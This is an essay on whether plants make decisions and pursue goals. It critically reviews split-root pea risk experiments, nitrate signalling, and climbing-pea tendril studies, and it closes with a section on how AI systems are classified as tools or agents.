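Creeping cinquefoil, *Potentilla reptans*, is a low plant that spreads by runners. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* cites a 2017 study of it by Gruntman and colleagues as an example of decision-making by shoots. The researchers simulated neighbours, varying their height and density independently. The plants grew tallest among short, dense neighbours, which they might outgrow. Among tall, dense ones they made broader leaves for their weight, which helps in shade. Among tall, sparse ones they tended to grow longer runners, which could take them out of the shade.

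Dodder only changes direction, whereas cinquefoil has three different ways of dealing with competition, and on average it used each where it was likely to work. Cinquefoil therefore fits the idea of selecting between courses of action much better. But it could also have inherited a fixed response to each situation, since it has presumably met all these kinds of neighbour throughout its evolution. The case for evaluation would be stronger if two plants in identical light responded differently because one was better able to outcompete its neighbours, for instance because it had more stored food.

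Velvetleaf, *Abutilon theophrasti*, is a common weed. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment that varied both the distribution of nutrients in the soil and the presence of a competitor:

| | Nutrients spread evenly | Nutrients in patches |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor | Roots spread broadly and evenly | Roots spread broadly and evenly |
| Competitor present | Roots avoid the neighbour's roots | Roots avoid the neighbour less and grow more in shared soil |

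The distribution of nutrients made no difference to a plant growing alone, but it changed how a plant responded to a neighbour. No simple order of priority between the two cues predicts this. If nutrients always took priority, their distribution should have affected the solitary plants too, and if neighbours always took priority, it shouldn't have mattered when a neighbour was present. Velvetleaf therefore passes the test for combining cues, which the experiment with roots and salt did not settle.

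Lee and colleagues conclude that the plant integrates information about nutrients and neighbours. This seems right, but the integration could take place separately in each root tip. For example, every tip could follow the hypothetical rule "keep growing unless there is a neighbour here and the soil is not rich". A solitary plant would then spread its roots evenly, whether the nutrients were evenly spread or in patches. If the plant had a neighbour and the nutrients were evenly spread, the tips would stop where the two root systems met. If there were a rich patch in the shared soil, the tips there would keep growing. This rule reproduces all four results, although no tip has any information about the rest of the plant.

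### Soil that is getting better or worse

Researchers often use a *split-root* plant to test whether one plant's roots affect each other. They remove the tip of a seedling's main root so that the seedling grows two equal roots, and put each in its own pot. The plant can then grow more root in one pot than in the other.

Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, did this with 360 pea plants. They supplied each pot with fertiliser at one of three constant concentrations (0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams per litre), or at a concentration that rose or fell steadily between the lowest and the highest. They tested 15 pairings of these treatments, with 24 plants in each, and harvested ten plants from each pairing after four and a half weeks and the rest after nine.

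When nutrient levels were steady in both pots, the plants grew more root in the richer one. But by the end of the experiment, they had grown the most root in pots with rising nutrients, even more than in pots kept at the highest concentration throughout. Roots in pots with falling nutrients weighed about as little as those kept at the lowest concentration, even though they had received five times as much fertiliser.

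At the early harvest, the rising pot contained 27% more root than the falling pot, even though the two had only just reached the same nutrient concentration and the rising pot had never been the richer one. This is strong evidence that the plants were not simply making better use of nutrients that arrived late, when they were large.

Shemesh and colleagues suggest that responding to trends may help plants anticipate where nutrients will be. The peas don't need to represent the future to respond to trends. Each root could compare the current nutrient level in its pot with the earlier level, as *E. coli* does over a few seconds, without comparing the two pots. It is also unclear how much the plants gained, since the changes in nutrients had only minor effects on their total growth and reproduction.

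### Peas that take risks

*Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, 2016) used the same technique for a subtler test. The researchers gave both pots the same nutrients on average, but kept the concentration constant in one and varied it in the other. If a plant responded only to the average, it should have grown equally in both.

The experiment was based on risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed to explain when an animal should prefer an unreliable source of food to a steady one. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) illustrates the idea with money. Most people would take a guaranteed $800 over a coin toss that pays either $1,000 or nothing. But someone stranded who needs $900 to get home should toss the coin, because $800 would not be enough. By the same logic, a plant in poor soil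 should favour the variable pot, which at least might provide enough nutrients, and a plant in rich soil should favour the constant one.

The peas grew more root in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher. According to Taylor's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot after three months.

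Shemesh and Dener (2014) had already presented an experiment of this kind at a conference, in *Beyond average*. The concentration in the variable pot changed at random, and they compared plants with low, medium and high energy reserves. Plants with low reserves grew 25% more root in the variable pot than in the constant one, while those with high reserves grew 58% more in the constant pot.

In *Decision-Making*, a commentary on the pea study, Schmid (2016) calls the result "a rational decision" of a kind researchers rarely see in animals. Dener and colleagues agree that the theory's predictions do not fit animals well. Peas may be unusually good at assessing risk, or they may have less to assess. An animal has to perceive and remember how much food each place provided, and errors in either can distort its preferences. A root is already in the soil and grows according to the nutrients that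 reach it.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment, so the finding still rests on one research group's work. *Neighbour presence, not identity, influences root and shoot allocation in pea* treats risk sensitivity in peas as established and gives it as a reason for working with them, but it tested only how peas respond to other plants.

### The same pattern without a comparison

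The result is surprising partly because it seems to require a plant to keep track of how much each pot varies. A simple calculation shows that it doesn't. Suppose that a root's growth in a week depends on the nutrients around it in that week, according to this invented curve *f*:

- f(0) = 0
- f(1) = 1
- f(2) = 5
- f(3) = 9
- f(4) = 10

The curve is S-shaped. At low concentrations each extra unit of nutrients helps more than the one before, perhaps because a root needs a minimum supply before it can grow properly. At high concentrations each extra unit helps less, because the root already has nearly all it can use.

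Now compare a constant pot with one that alternates weekly between two concentrations:

| Average nutrients | Variable pot alternates between | Weekly growth in constant pot | Average weekly growth in variable pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 5 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 9 | (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 |

The variable pot is worth more to the plant in poor soil, the constant pot is worth more in rich soil, and in between it makes no difference. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, a mathematical result about averages. Where a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average input, so variation helps. The opposite holds where the curve bends downwards, so variation hurts. *Jensen's Inequality Predicts Effects of Environmental Variation* recommends that ecologists use the inequality to predict how environmental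 variation affects living things.

So far, this explains only why a plant *should* prefer one pot to the other. But suppose each root grows in proportion to *f* in its own pot. After ten weeks at an average of 1, the root in the constant pot has grown 10 units. The root in the variable pot has grown 5 units a week for five weeks and not at all for the other five, for a total of 25. At an average of 3, the root in the constant pot grows 90 units and the root in the variable pot grows 75. The preference switches as the theory predicts, although neither root has any information about the other pot and nothing in the plant has measured how much either pot varies.

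Dener and colleagues themselves raise an explanation of this type. They say nitrogen may have non-linear effects on each root and on the whole plant, and these could explain some of the results without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variation. They point out that animals, too, can seem sensitive to risk because of how they perceive and learn, even if these traits aren't adaptations to risk. Shemesh told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the peas probably have "an arsenal of simple rules" of the form "If X happens, do Y".

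### Does a choice require a comparison?

One could say that none of this matters, because the plant ended up with more root in the better pot and that is what choosing well means. Kacelnik comes close to this view in the Oxford article. He proposes to model the decision processes of peas "just as one would model an intelligent agent", but denies that peas are intelligent in the sense used for humans or other animals. There is a practical case for this approach. Biologists studied how animals choose food long before they could trace the brain mechanisms involved, and a theory of what an animal ought to prefer was often the best guide they had.

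But the outcome alone can't be enough to count as a choice. If the roots of two separate pea plants, one in the constant pot and one in the variable pot, both followed the invented curve, they would differ in weight exactly as the two halves of the split-root plant did, and the difference would reverse in richer soil. Nobody would say that the pair had chosen between the pots. If the halves of a single plant behave just as two separate plants would, it is hard to see why joining them at the stem should turn the difference into a choice.

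Someone who defends decisions in plants might reply that the leech also selects between swimming and crawling without comparing them in any one place. But the leech's nerve cells that favour swimming and those that favour crawling affect each other, so the strength of support for one option changes what happens to the other. The two separate peas have no such connection. Choosing seems to require that each option's prospects affect how far the system pursues the others, even if no central part compares them.

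This condition fits the earlier two-part definition of a decision, which requires the system to evaluate alternatives and not merely respond to each. Experimenters can check it by changing only one pot and seeing whether the root in the other grows differently.

Even that would not be conclusive, because competition for sugar could produce the same effect. Two plants in the same pot also slow each other's growth by competing for nutrients, but they aren't making a choice together. A root's response to a signal about conditions in the other pot is therefore better evidence of a comparison than its response to a shortage caused by the other root.

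David Robinson (2022), in *OPT‐ing out*, shows that competition and local growth can easily look like coordination. Many biologists think that a plant adjusts its roots and shoots to the best balance for its conditions, growing relatively more root when nutrients are scarce. In Robinson's model, roots and shoots each grow only according to the resources they capture themselves. The model closely matched the growth of petunias at two levels of phosphorus, including the changing balance of root and shoot. Robinson adjusted the model to fit the data and says that plants don't really work like this, so the match doesn't show that real roots and shoots grow independently, but it does show that a balance that seems to suit the plant is weak evidence of coordination.

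### Signals between roots

Experiments with nitrate, the main form of nitrogen in most well-aired soils, provide better evidence of coordination. Li, Patrick and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the early and conserved molecular mechanisms of root nitrogen foraging*, grew split-root plants with nitrate on both sides, on neither side, or on one side only. Roots with nitrate grew more when the other side had none than when both sides had it. Roots without nitrate grew less when the other side had some than when neither side did. If roots responded only to their own surroundings, they would have grown equally in each comparison.

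This happened in thale cress, maize and the tomato variety M82. Another tomato variety, Heinz 1706, responded to nitrate only locally, as did a thale cress mutant that lacks SDG8, a protein that helps control gene activity. Li and colleagues also report earlier evidence that plants without their shoots stop responding to the other half but keep the local response. The influence therefore seems to travel from root to shoot and back.

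Biologists have identified part of the route. *Shoot-to-root mobile CEPD-like 2 integrates shoot nitrogen status* explains that starved roots of thale cress release a small peptide, CEP, which travels up to the shoot in the water-carrying vessels. The shoot detects it and produces two other small proteins, which travel down to the roots in the vessels that carry sugar. In the roots that are not starved, these proteins increase production of a nitrate transporter, a protein that brings nitrate into the cells, so those roots take up more nitrate.

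Some of the evidence is firmer than the rest. Salvatore, Pierik and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case*, tested which results hold when the method changes. Thale cress grew longer side roots on the side with more nitrate whether it was 15 or 20 days old, and whether its roots were in light or darkness. But another result depended on the light. In darkness, roots with little nitrate grew less if the plant's other half had plenty than if it also had little. In the light they grew more, probably because plants with little nitrate on both sides were starving. The experiment also wastes most of its seeds, since Salvatore and colleagues started with 300 to get about 30 suitable plants.

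The slower growth on the poor side may not require a signal to hold it back either. Boer, Santos Teixeira and Ten Tusscher (2020), in *Modeling of Root Nitrate Responses Suggests Preferential Foraging Arises From the Integration*, used a mathematical model to test which known mechanisms could produce the whole pattern. They found that competition for carbon, which roots receive as sugar, could explain part of the slower growth, and that the rest could come from the plant searching less for nitrate once it has a good supply. Their model does use a signal of need from the starved roots to explain the extra growth on the rich side. It also includes a second signal, the hormone cytokinin, which reflects how much nitrate the plant is finding. When the total supply is too low, this second signal stops the plant from putting too much growth into one good patch, so it keeps searching elsewhere.

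This comes closer to a comparison than anything in the dodder or velvetleaf experiments. A well-supplied root grows according to both the nitrate around it and a signal that other roots are short of nitrate. The supply on each side affects growth on the other, partly through signalling, though no part of the plant has to list and rank the options. By the condition suggested above, thale cress probably makes a simple choice about where to look for nitrate.

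### What would settle the case of the peas

A plant could compare average supplies without any information about how much they vary, so it doesn't follow that peas compare *risks*. The known signals might produce the risk result by themselves. If both pots are poor on average, starved roots send a strong signal of need. When the variable pot has a good week, its roots have nitrate and receive the signal at the same time, so they should grow a lot. The constant pot never has such a week. If both pots are rich, the signal is weak and this advantage disappears. This is a guess about peas, because most of the evidence about the signals comes from thale cress.

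Researchers could start by comparing three groups of split-root peas, all with the same low average of nutrients. Some plants would have two constant pots, some two variable pots, and some one of each. If roots responded only to the nutrients in their own pot, then under the invented curve they would grow 1 unit a week in a constant pot and 2.5 in a variable pot, whatever was in the plant's other pot. If the plants with one of each instead grew 0.5 in the constant pot and 3 in the variable pot, the two halves of the root system would be affecting each other.

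The next step would be to separate the effects of nitrate signals from those of competition for sugar. M82 and Heinz 1706 tomatoes look useful for this because only M82 adjusts its roots in one place in response to nitrate in another. If both varieties switched between variable and constant pots as the peas did, and equally strongly, nitrate signals would not be needed to explain the switch. If only M82 switched, they probably would be. Researchers would first have to check that the two varieties respond similarly to different concentrations when both pots are the same, since different growth curves could make their risk preferences appear different.

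Showing that information about *variation* passes between roots would be harder still. An experimenter could add the CEP peptide to one half of a plant, either steadily or in pulses with the same average, while keeping the nitrate constant in both pots. If the other half grew differently in the two cases, that would show a response to the variation, but not necessarily that anything had measured it. The shoot's response to the peptide may be nonlinear, and Jensen's inequality would then again produce a difference without any such measurement.

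If a signal about how much one pot varied changed how the plant grew in the other, the plant would be comparing risks about as literally as some animals do. It may be unreasonable to require more than that, because nerve cells also respond to their inputs along curves, and an animal's taste for risk may come from those curves too. For now, the pea experiment shows that plants can end up with more root in the pot that is better according to the theory, but not that they do so by comparing the two pots.

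## What separates pursuing a goal from feedback control

Thale cress seems to pursue nitrate when it grows more root where there is nitrate, and a young stem seems to pursue light when it bends again after someone moves the lamp. A thermostat also makes corrections until a room reaches a certain temperature, but few people think it pursues anything. If having goals is part of what makes something an agent, having a goal has to involve more than making such corrections.

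### Persistence and plasticity of means

In 1950 the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a definition of goal-directedness that would cover people, plants and machines, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel took it up in 1977. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the definition rests on two features of behaviour. A system has *persistence* if it returns to its course after a disturbance. It has *plasticity* if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. This differs from a genotype's capacity to develop in different ways, which is also called plasticity. Bianchi (2025), in *Plant Actions?*, illustrates both features with an example from the biologist Daniel McShea and a colleague. A student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to class shows persistence, and one who gets to the same room from either the dining hall or the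 dormitory shows plasticity.

Persistence alone doesn't separate pursuing a goal from feedback control, because a thermostat is persistent too. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on and stays on for longer. An ordinary thermostat has little plasticity of means, because it has only one way to warm the room. But an engineer could connect it to a boiler, a heat pump and motorised blinds, and program it to try the next whenever one failed. It would then have both persistence and plasticity, but it would still only compare a measured temperature with a set one. McShea prefers to ask how much persistence and plasticity a system has, instead of looking for a strict definition. That is sensible, but it means giving up a sharp distinction between pursuing a goal and feedback control.

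A marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. To exclude it, Nagel added a condition that Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the correction must not follow from the disturbance by simple physical law. The marble fails this condition because gravity makes it roll back, but a thermostat meets it because an electrician could wire it to respond differently to a cold room.

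Behaviour also leaves the goal unclear. A seedling that bends towards a window gets its tip into the light, makes more sugar and improves its chances of leaving seeds, and any of these could be the goal. Sometimes the goal doesn't exist. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, so feedback from the stream can't be guiding it. Okasha concludes that goals must depend on something inside the system, most plausibly a state that represents the goal. The system might compare that state with its actual condition and then change the condition.

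This sounds a lot like a thermostat with a dial. Someone could reply that the dial has only derived content, meaning content it gets from the people who make and use it, but that reopens the dispute over whether plants have representations of their own. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that only our reaction to these cases unites them. A tadpole turning into a frog and a salmon swimming upstream may both just remind us of somebody trying to do something.

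Some plants do well on the behavioural measures. Gianoli's *The behavioural ecology of climbing plants* (2015) describes *Syngonium*, a tropical climber that sends a thin stem across the forest floor towards darkness, where tree trunks tend to be. If the stem hasn't reached a tree after about two metres, or roughly 30 segments, the plant goes back to growing as a compact rosette of leaves. It alternates between the two forms until it finds a tree. The plant persists and changes what it does when an attempt fails, but a two-line program could do the same by counting segments and switching form at 30.

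### Functions and goals

On the selected-effects view, a trait's function depends on past selection, whereas a goal guides behaviour now. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Behaviour can have both, and the two can differ. Okasha discusses a 1973 example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Certain freshwater plankton move up and down over the day, and experiments with lamps show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took constant light to be the goal and a steady supply of oxygen to be the function. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be escape from predators, but it would still differ from the goal. With a lamp in the wrong place, the plankton would presumably keep their light constant by moving towards the fish that eat them.

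Lee and colleagues describe how seedlings of the climbing plant *Monstera gigantea* grow towards dark patches, which usually mark the bases of trunks, and switch to growing up towards the light once they reach a trunk. The first stage presumably serves to get the plant into the light, even though darkness guides the seedling. A dark board in a sunny clearing would probably attract it too.

The usefulness of a plant's growth, or of flowering in thale cress, is evidence of a function but not, by itself, of a goal. To find out what guides a behaviour, an experimenter has to separate the cue from the benefit.

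### Do a plant's parts share a purpose?

A trait such as the heart has a function, while a goal such as escape belongs to the whole organism. Okasha therefore argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, normally the organism's own survival and reproduction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this requirement among the main conclusions of the first part of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*.

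The idea is clearer in cases where unity breaks down. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y. This benefits the chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and pass on the parasite. A biologist could not explain the climbing by what is good for the ant.

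Shoots and roots compete for sugar, and branches of the same tree shade each other, but this isn't a conflict of purpose in Okasha's sense. The parts of an ungrafted plant share nearly all their genes, and a root that starved the leaves would soon starve too. Real conflicts do occur in plants. In thyme, for example, genes in the mitochondria can stop a plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through seeds, so making pollen doesn't help spread their genes. Such conflicts are exceptions in both plants and animals, and most plants probably meet the requirement about as well as most animals do.

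The roots and branches of a grafted apple tree depend on each other but have no common evolutionary interest, which suggests that the requirement is about evolution more than control. If the tree acts as one thing, it must be because of how its parts work together now. Perfect harmony can't be necessary for pursuing a goal either. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place may keep reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, treat this as a clash among the infant's own habits and goals, but still count the behaviour as goal-directed.

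Unity of purpose makes it useful to talk about an organism *as if* it had a goal when explaining how it evolved. It doesn't show that a plant literally pursues anything, and Okasha doesn't say it does.

### Two tests with a rat and a lever

Psychologists who study animals use a stricter standard. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues call an action goal-directed only if it depends on how much the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. Otherwise, they call it a habit.

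*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains how experimenters test the first condition. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it no longer wants them, and offers it the lever and the chain again. If the rat was pressing the lever to get pellets, it should now press less but keep pulling the chain. The second reward matters because a full rat might do less of everything. Experimenters usually give no rewards during this test, so that the rat can't learn from it that the lever brings something it doesn't want.

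In the test of the second condition, the rat is still hungry, but pellets arrive whether or not it presses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any second a press used to bring a pellet with probability 0.05 and doing nothing brought none. Now the probability is 0.05 either way:

- Before: 0.05 − 0 = 0.05
- After: 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

When pressing no longer makes any difference, a rat that is sensitive to this presses less. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes an experiment that gave the same rats both tests, using a lever and a tilting device. The second test closely resembles the changed-effects test, and a thermostat fails both for the same reason.

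A thermostat stops heating a warm room because the warmth acts directly on its sensor, so it doesn't pass the first test, though it may seem to. The rat gets full without touching the lever, so to press less, it has to connect the lever with pellets, and the pellets with how little it now wants them. A root that takes up less nitrate once the plant has plenty is closer to the thermostat than to the rat.

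Okasha thinks the second condition is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn what causes what. Okasha proposes instead that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. Whether behaviour meets this standard depends heavily on how hard people have looked for another explanation. *Portia* spiders, for instance, make detours that look planned, but experiments suggest they move according to whether there are horizontal lines in view.

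A better reason not to require either condition for minimal agency is that the two tests separate actions with a goal in mind from habitual actions, which are still actions. For example, someone might flick a light switch out of habit while knowing that the power is off. Passing the tests would be excellent evidence that a plant is an agent, but failing them would not show that it isn't.

### Roots and their obstacles

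Roots that meet a stone turn sideways, and once past the edge, they can respond to gravity again and grow down. They persist, as a stream does when it flows round a stone, but so far this behaviour requires only responses to touch and gravity.

Roots may not rely on touch alone. *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness* (Guerra, Bonato and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that roots fail to navigate round obstacles when the soil contains activated charcoal, which soaks up many of the chemicals roots release. A likely explanation is that these chemicals build up beside the obstacle and slow the root's growth there. The root would then create its own warning of the stone, much as the amoebas in the maze created the gradient they followed, and it would still need no plan.

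Lee and colleagues also mention experiments in which roots could grow down or towards moisture, but not both. The result could come from adding two bends together, one caused by gravity and the other by moisture. The root would follow the stronger one, or grow at an angle if they were close in strength. It would be more interesting if the balance depended on how much the plant needed water. Even then, drought might just make the root tip more sensitive to moisture, so this would still fall short of what the rat does.

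### Peas reaching for a pole

The growing tips of many plants sway in circles, which Darwin called circumnutation. *Autonomously shaping natural climbing plants* attributes the swaying of climbing beans to unequal growth on different sides of the stem, caused by reversible differences in the water content of the cells. Swaying makes a climber more likely to hit a support, but a blind man sweeping a stick and a lawn sprinkler both cover the ground in this way, so the movement alone doesn't show whether the plant is pursuing a goal. *Motor cognition in plants* makes the most ambitious claim, that the tendril movements of climbing peas clearly show plants adjusting their behaviour "purposefully to achieve their goals".

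The main evidence comes from Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padua. Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible control of movement in plants*, grew peas singly, some of them 12 cm from a wooden pole, and photographed them every three minutes with two cameras. Software tracked the tips of the tendrils in three dimensions until they began to coil round the pole. Some plants had a thin pole (1.2 cm), some a thick one (3 cm), some only a photograph of a pole on the wall, and some nothing. These are the medians:

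| | Thin pole | Thick pole | Photo of thin pole | Photo of thick pole | No pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (mm/min) | 1.90 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Top speed (mm/min) | 12.1 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Widest gap between tendril tips (mm) | 45.6 | 37.4 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 52.1 |

Tendrils moved faster and opened wider when approaching the thin pole than the thick one. The photographs made no significant difference. Because the tendrils differed before touching the poles, Guerra and colleagues conclude that the plants sense how thick a pole is and plan accordingly.

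People and monkeys do the opposite and open their hands wider for thicker objects. Guerra and colleagues suggest that peas open less for a thick pole to save energy, because coiling round it will take more. But the 2022 paper suggests that a greater opening may save energy for coiling, so saving energy seems able to explain either result. The tests were also one-tailed, which is appropriate only if the researchers had predicted the direction, and the comparison with animals predicted the other one. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p values, taking the differences in opening (0.044) and average speed (0.029) above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference in top speed (0.001) would remain significant. The plants with a pole in the first comparison and those with a thin pole in the second have identical medians on every measure, so they were probably the same plants, which would mean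 the two comparisons aren't independent.

Even if the difference is real, it needn't come from anything like sizing up a target. The researchers had blackened the poles with charcoal and lined the chambers with reflective film. From 12 cm away, a thick pole covers about 14° of the view and a thin one about 6°, so the thick pole blocks more reflected light from that side. Light affects how stems grow, and a flat photograph on the wall wouldn't cast the same shade. A thick pole also takes up more of the pot. The photographs therefore rule out a response to the *look* of a pole, but several physical effects of having one there remain possible explanations.

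The group's later work points to the soil. When they lifted the pole out of the ground, the peas kept swaying and eventually fell over. In the 2022 experiment they used poles with one thickness below ground and another above, and ten plants for each kind:

| Below ground | Above ground | Median time to reach the pole | Widest gap between tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Thin | 1,145 minutes | 39 mm |
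| Thick | Thick | 1,638 minutes | 30 mm |
| Thin | Thick | 2,592 minutes | 53 mm |
| Thick | Thin | 2,350 minutes | 43 mm |

Guerra and colleagues take this as evidence that the roots signal the pole's thickness to the shoot. The third row fits, because those tendrils opened wide, as they do for thin poles. The fourth row doesn't fit, because the opening should have been about 30 mm if the roots set it, and it was 43 mm. Guerra and colleagues reply that a movement suited to a thick pole also works for a thin one, but then the tendrils should still have moved as they do towards a thick pole.

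Age may matter as well. Plants grasped the thick poles at a median age of 21 days and the thin poles at 14 days, although the final approach to the thick poles took only about eight hours longer. The older plants may have been using later leaves, with different tendrils. The reported test statistics are also too large for groups of ten with one measurement per plant, so the analysis seems to have treated several measurements from the same plant as independent.

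In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants* (2024), Guerra, Bruno and colleagues compared successive leaves and suggested that peas improve their approach by trial and error. That would be much closer to pursuing a goal, because failures would change later attempts. But later leaves also grow on a larger plant. To separate learning from growth, researchers could hide the pole until the last leaf developed. If peas learn from their misses, those leaves should do worse than leaves of the same age on plants that had the pole all along.

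Darwin had already noticed something like a response to failure in tendrils. A tendril that meets a smooth glass rod winds round it a little, then unwinds and resumes its searching movements. It may be giving up on a useless support, or coiling may need a rougher surface than glass.

### Giving a plant the rat's tests

None of these root and pea experiments included either of Dickinson's tests. A plant version would need a movement that the plant already makes, as a rat explores its cage, and two outcomes that aren't naturally connected to that movement. The circular swaying of a pea could serve as the movement. In the 2022 experiment, the longest circles took about 100 minutes in plants with ordinary poles, so one trial per circle would allow at least 14 trials a day.

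A camera would follow the tip of the plant as it moved in a circle. Whenever the tip was on the left, a lamp would brighten for a few minutes, and whenever it was on the right, the roots would get some water. For half the plants, the sides would be swapped. The lamp would be directly overhead so that its light didn't make the plant lean either way. Each trained plant would have a partner that received light and water at the same times, wherever its own tip was. Further tests would be worthwhile only if trained plants came to spend more time on the two rewarded sides than their partners did.

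If they did, the researchers would soak the soil of some plants for a day and give others a day of bright light. They would then film all of them with neither reward available. A plant that had been leaning right for water should lean right less after the soaking, but not after the bright day. A plant that had been leaning left for light should lean left less after the bright day, but not after the soaking. In the second test, the researchers would retrain the plants, then deliver water at the same rate wherever the tip was, while light still depended on leaning left. Only the leaning to the right should decline.

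A success would be hard to explain by feedback control, since neither wet soil nor bright light from above would steer the tip to a particular side. A failure would be harder to interpret, because water may take so long to affect a pea's leaves that the tip has already moved to the other side of its circle, whereas a rat gets its pellet within seconds. The researchers would first need to measure that delay, and perhaps slow the swaying by growing the plants somewhere cooler.

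## How AI systems are divided into tools and agents

Software developers call a program an agent without first giving it the tests used on rats. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that "agentic" is a technical term in their field, whereas philosophers who discuss agency are usually concerned with intentions and the mental states that cause actions.

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent selling a house. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI agents resemble legal agents because developers design them to achieve another party's objectives. A bacterium swimming towards sugar may be an agent in the philosophers' sense but not in the legal one, because it doesn't act on anyone else's behalf.

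### Wide definitions and sliding scales

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or switches. The simplest type, the simple reflex agent, applies a fixed rule to what it currently senses and keeps no record of the past. A thermostat fits this description, and so does a spam filter, if receiving an email counts as perceiving and moving it to the junk folder counts as acting.

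*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) also cites the same book for a stricter description, in which an AI agent operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists for a long time, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. A thermostat arguably does the first three but doesn't create goals, so two people can cite the same textbook and disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

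In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned, in a passage Bent quotes, that "agent" might become a "noise term". Companies now also disagree about what the word means. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. A program in which a language model reads customers' complaints and sends each one to either billing or repairs would meet LangChain's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

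Other researchers avoid a strict definition and describe degrees. Chan and colleagues (2023) list four features that make a system more agentic:

- its designers have specified less about how it should reach its goal
- it affects the world more directly, without a person in between
- it behaves more as if it were pursuing a goal
- it plans further ahead

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead profile each system's autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. A profile is more informative than a single score because a system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. A self-driving taxi, for example, has high autonomy and can do a lot of damage, but it does only one kind of job. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers. Neither approach supplies a threshold, so a regulator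 who wanted extra tests for agents would still have to decide where on each scale the tests should begin to apply.

### Minimum requirements

Bent also accepts degrees, but only for systems that first meet three requirements:

- **Impact.** The system takes actions that change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
- **Goals.** It pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to its environment.
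- **State awareness.** It keeps an up-to-date record of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions.

Simple chatbots and basic classification systems, such as an ordinary spam filter, count as tools because they only turn an input into an output. A coding agent would normally count as an agent, though Bent treats language models with tools as borderline, depending on how engineers have set them up. Recommendation systems are also borderline, since some keep a lasting record of each user and many don't.

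Bent doesn't apply the requirements consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which give answers from a fixed set of rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it can't improve with experience. A better reason to exclude many expert systems is that they only give advice and don't change anything themselves.

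Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets five requirements, all of which a system must meet at least in part:

1. It has standing intent, a commitment that organises what it does over time.
2. It perceives its situation.
3. It appraises significance, weighing how much the situation matters.
4. It selects among the behaviours open to it, within limits on what it may do.
5. It uses feedback to revise what it does.

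Ferreira then scores systems on these five elements and four others, which concern whether, when and how a system decides to act, and whether it leaves a record. An element scores 1 if fully present, ½ if partly present and 0 if absent. The average measures how complete a system's agency is, but doesn't determine whether the system is an agent.

| System | What starts its behaviour | Average score | Agent? |
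|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature crosses the setting | 22% | No |
| Scheduled automation rule | Clock or a set condition | 22% | No |
| Chatbot without lasting memory | User's message | 33% | No |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | User's message, then results from tools | 39% | Yes |
| Program that learns a game by playing itself | State of the game and expected reward | 50% | Yes |
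| Coding agent | Assigned task, then results from tools | 56% | Yes |

Appraisal is the only element that separates the chatbot from the chat assistant. To appraise, a system must draw on something it keeps beyond the current input, such as a memory or a prediction of what an action would cause. It must also weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. A thermostat does neither. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request judges only the current conversation. A chat assistant may consider what would happen if it sent an email, and then send it, change it or ask the user first.

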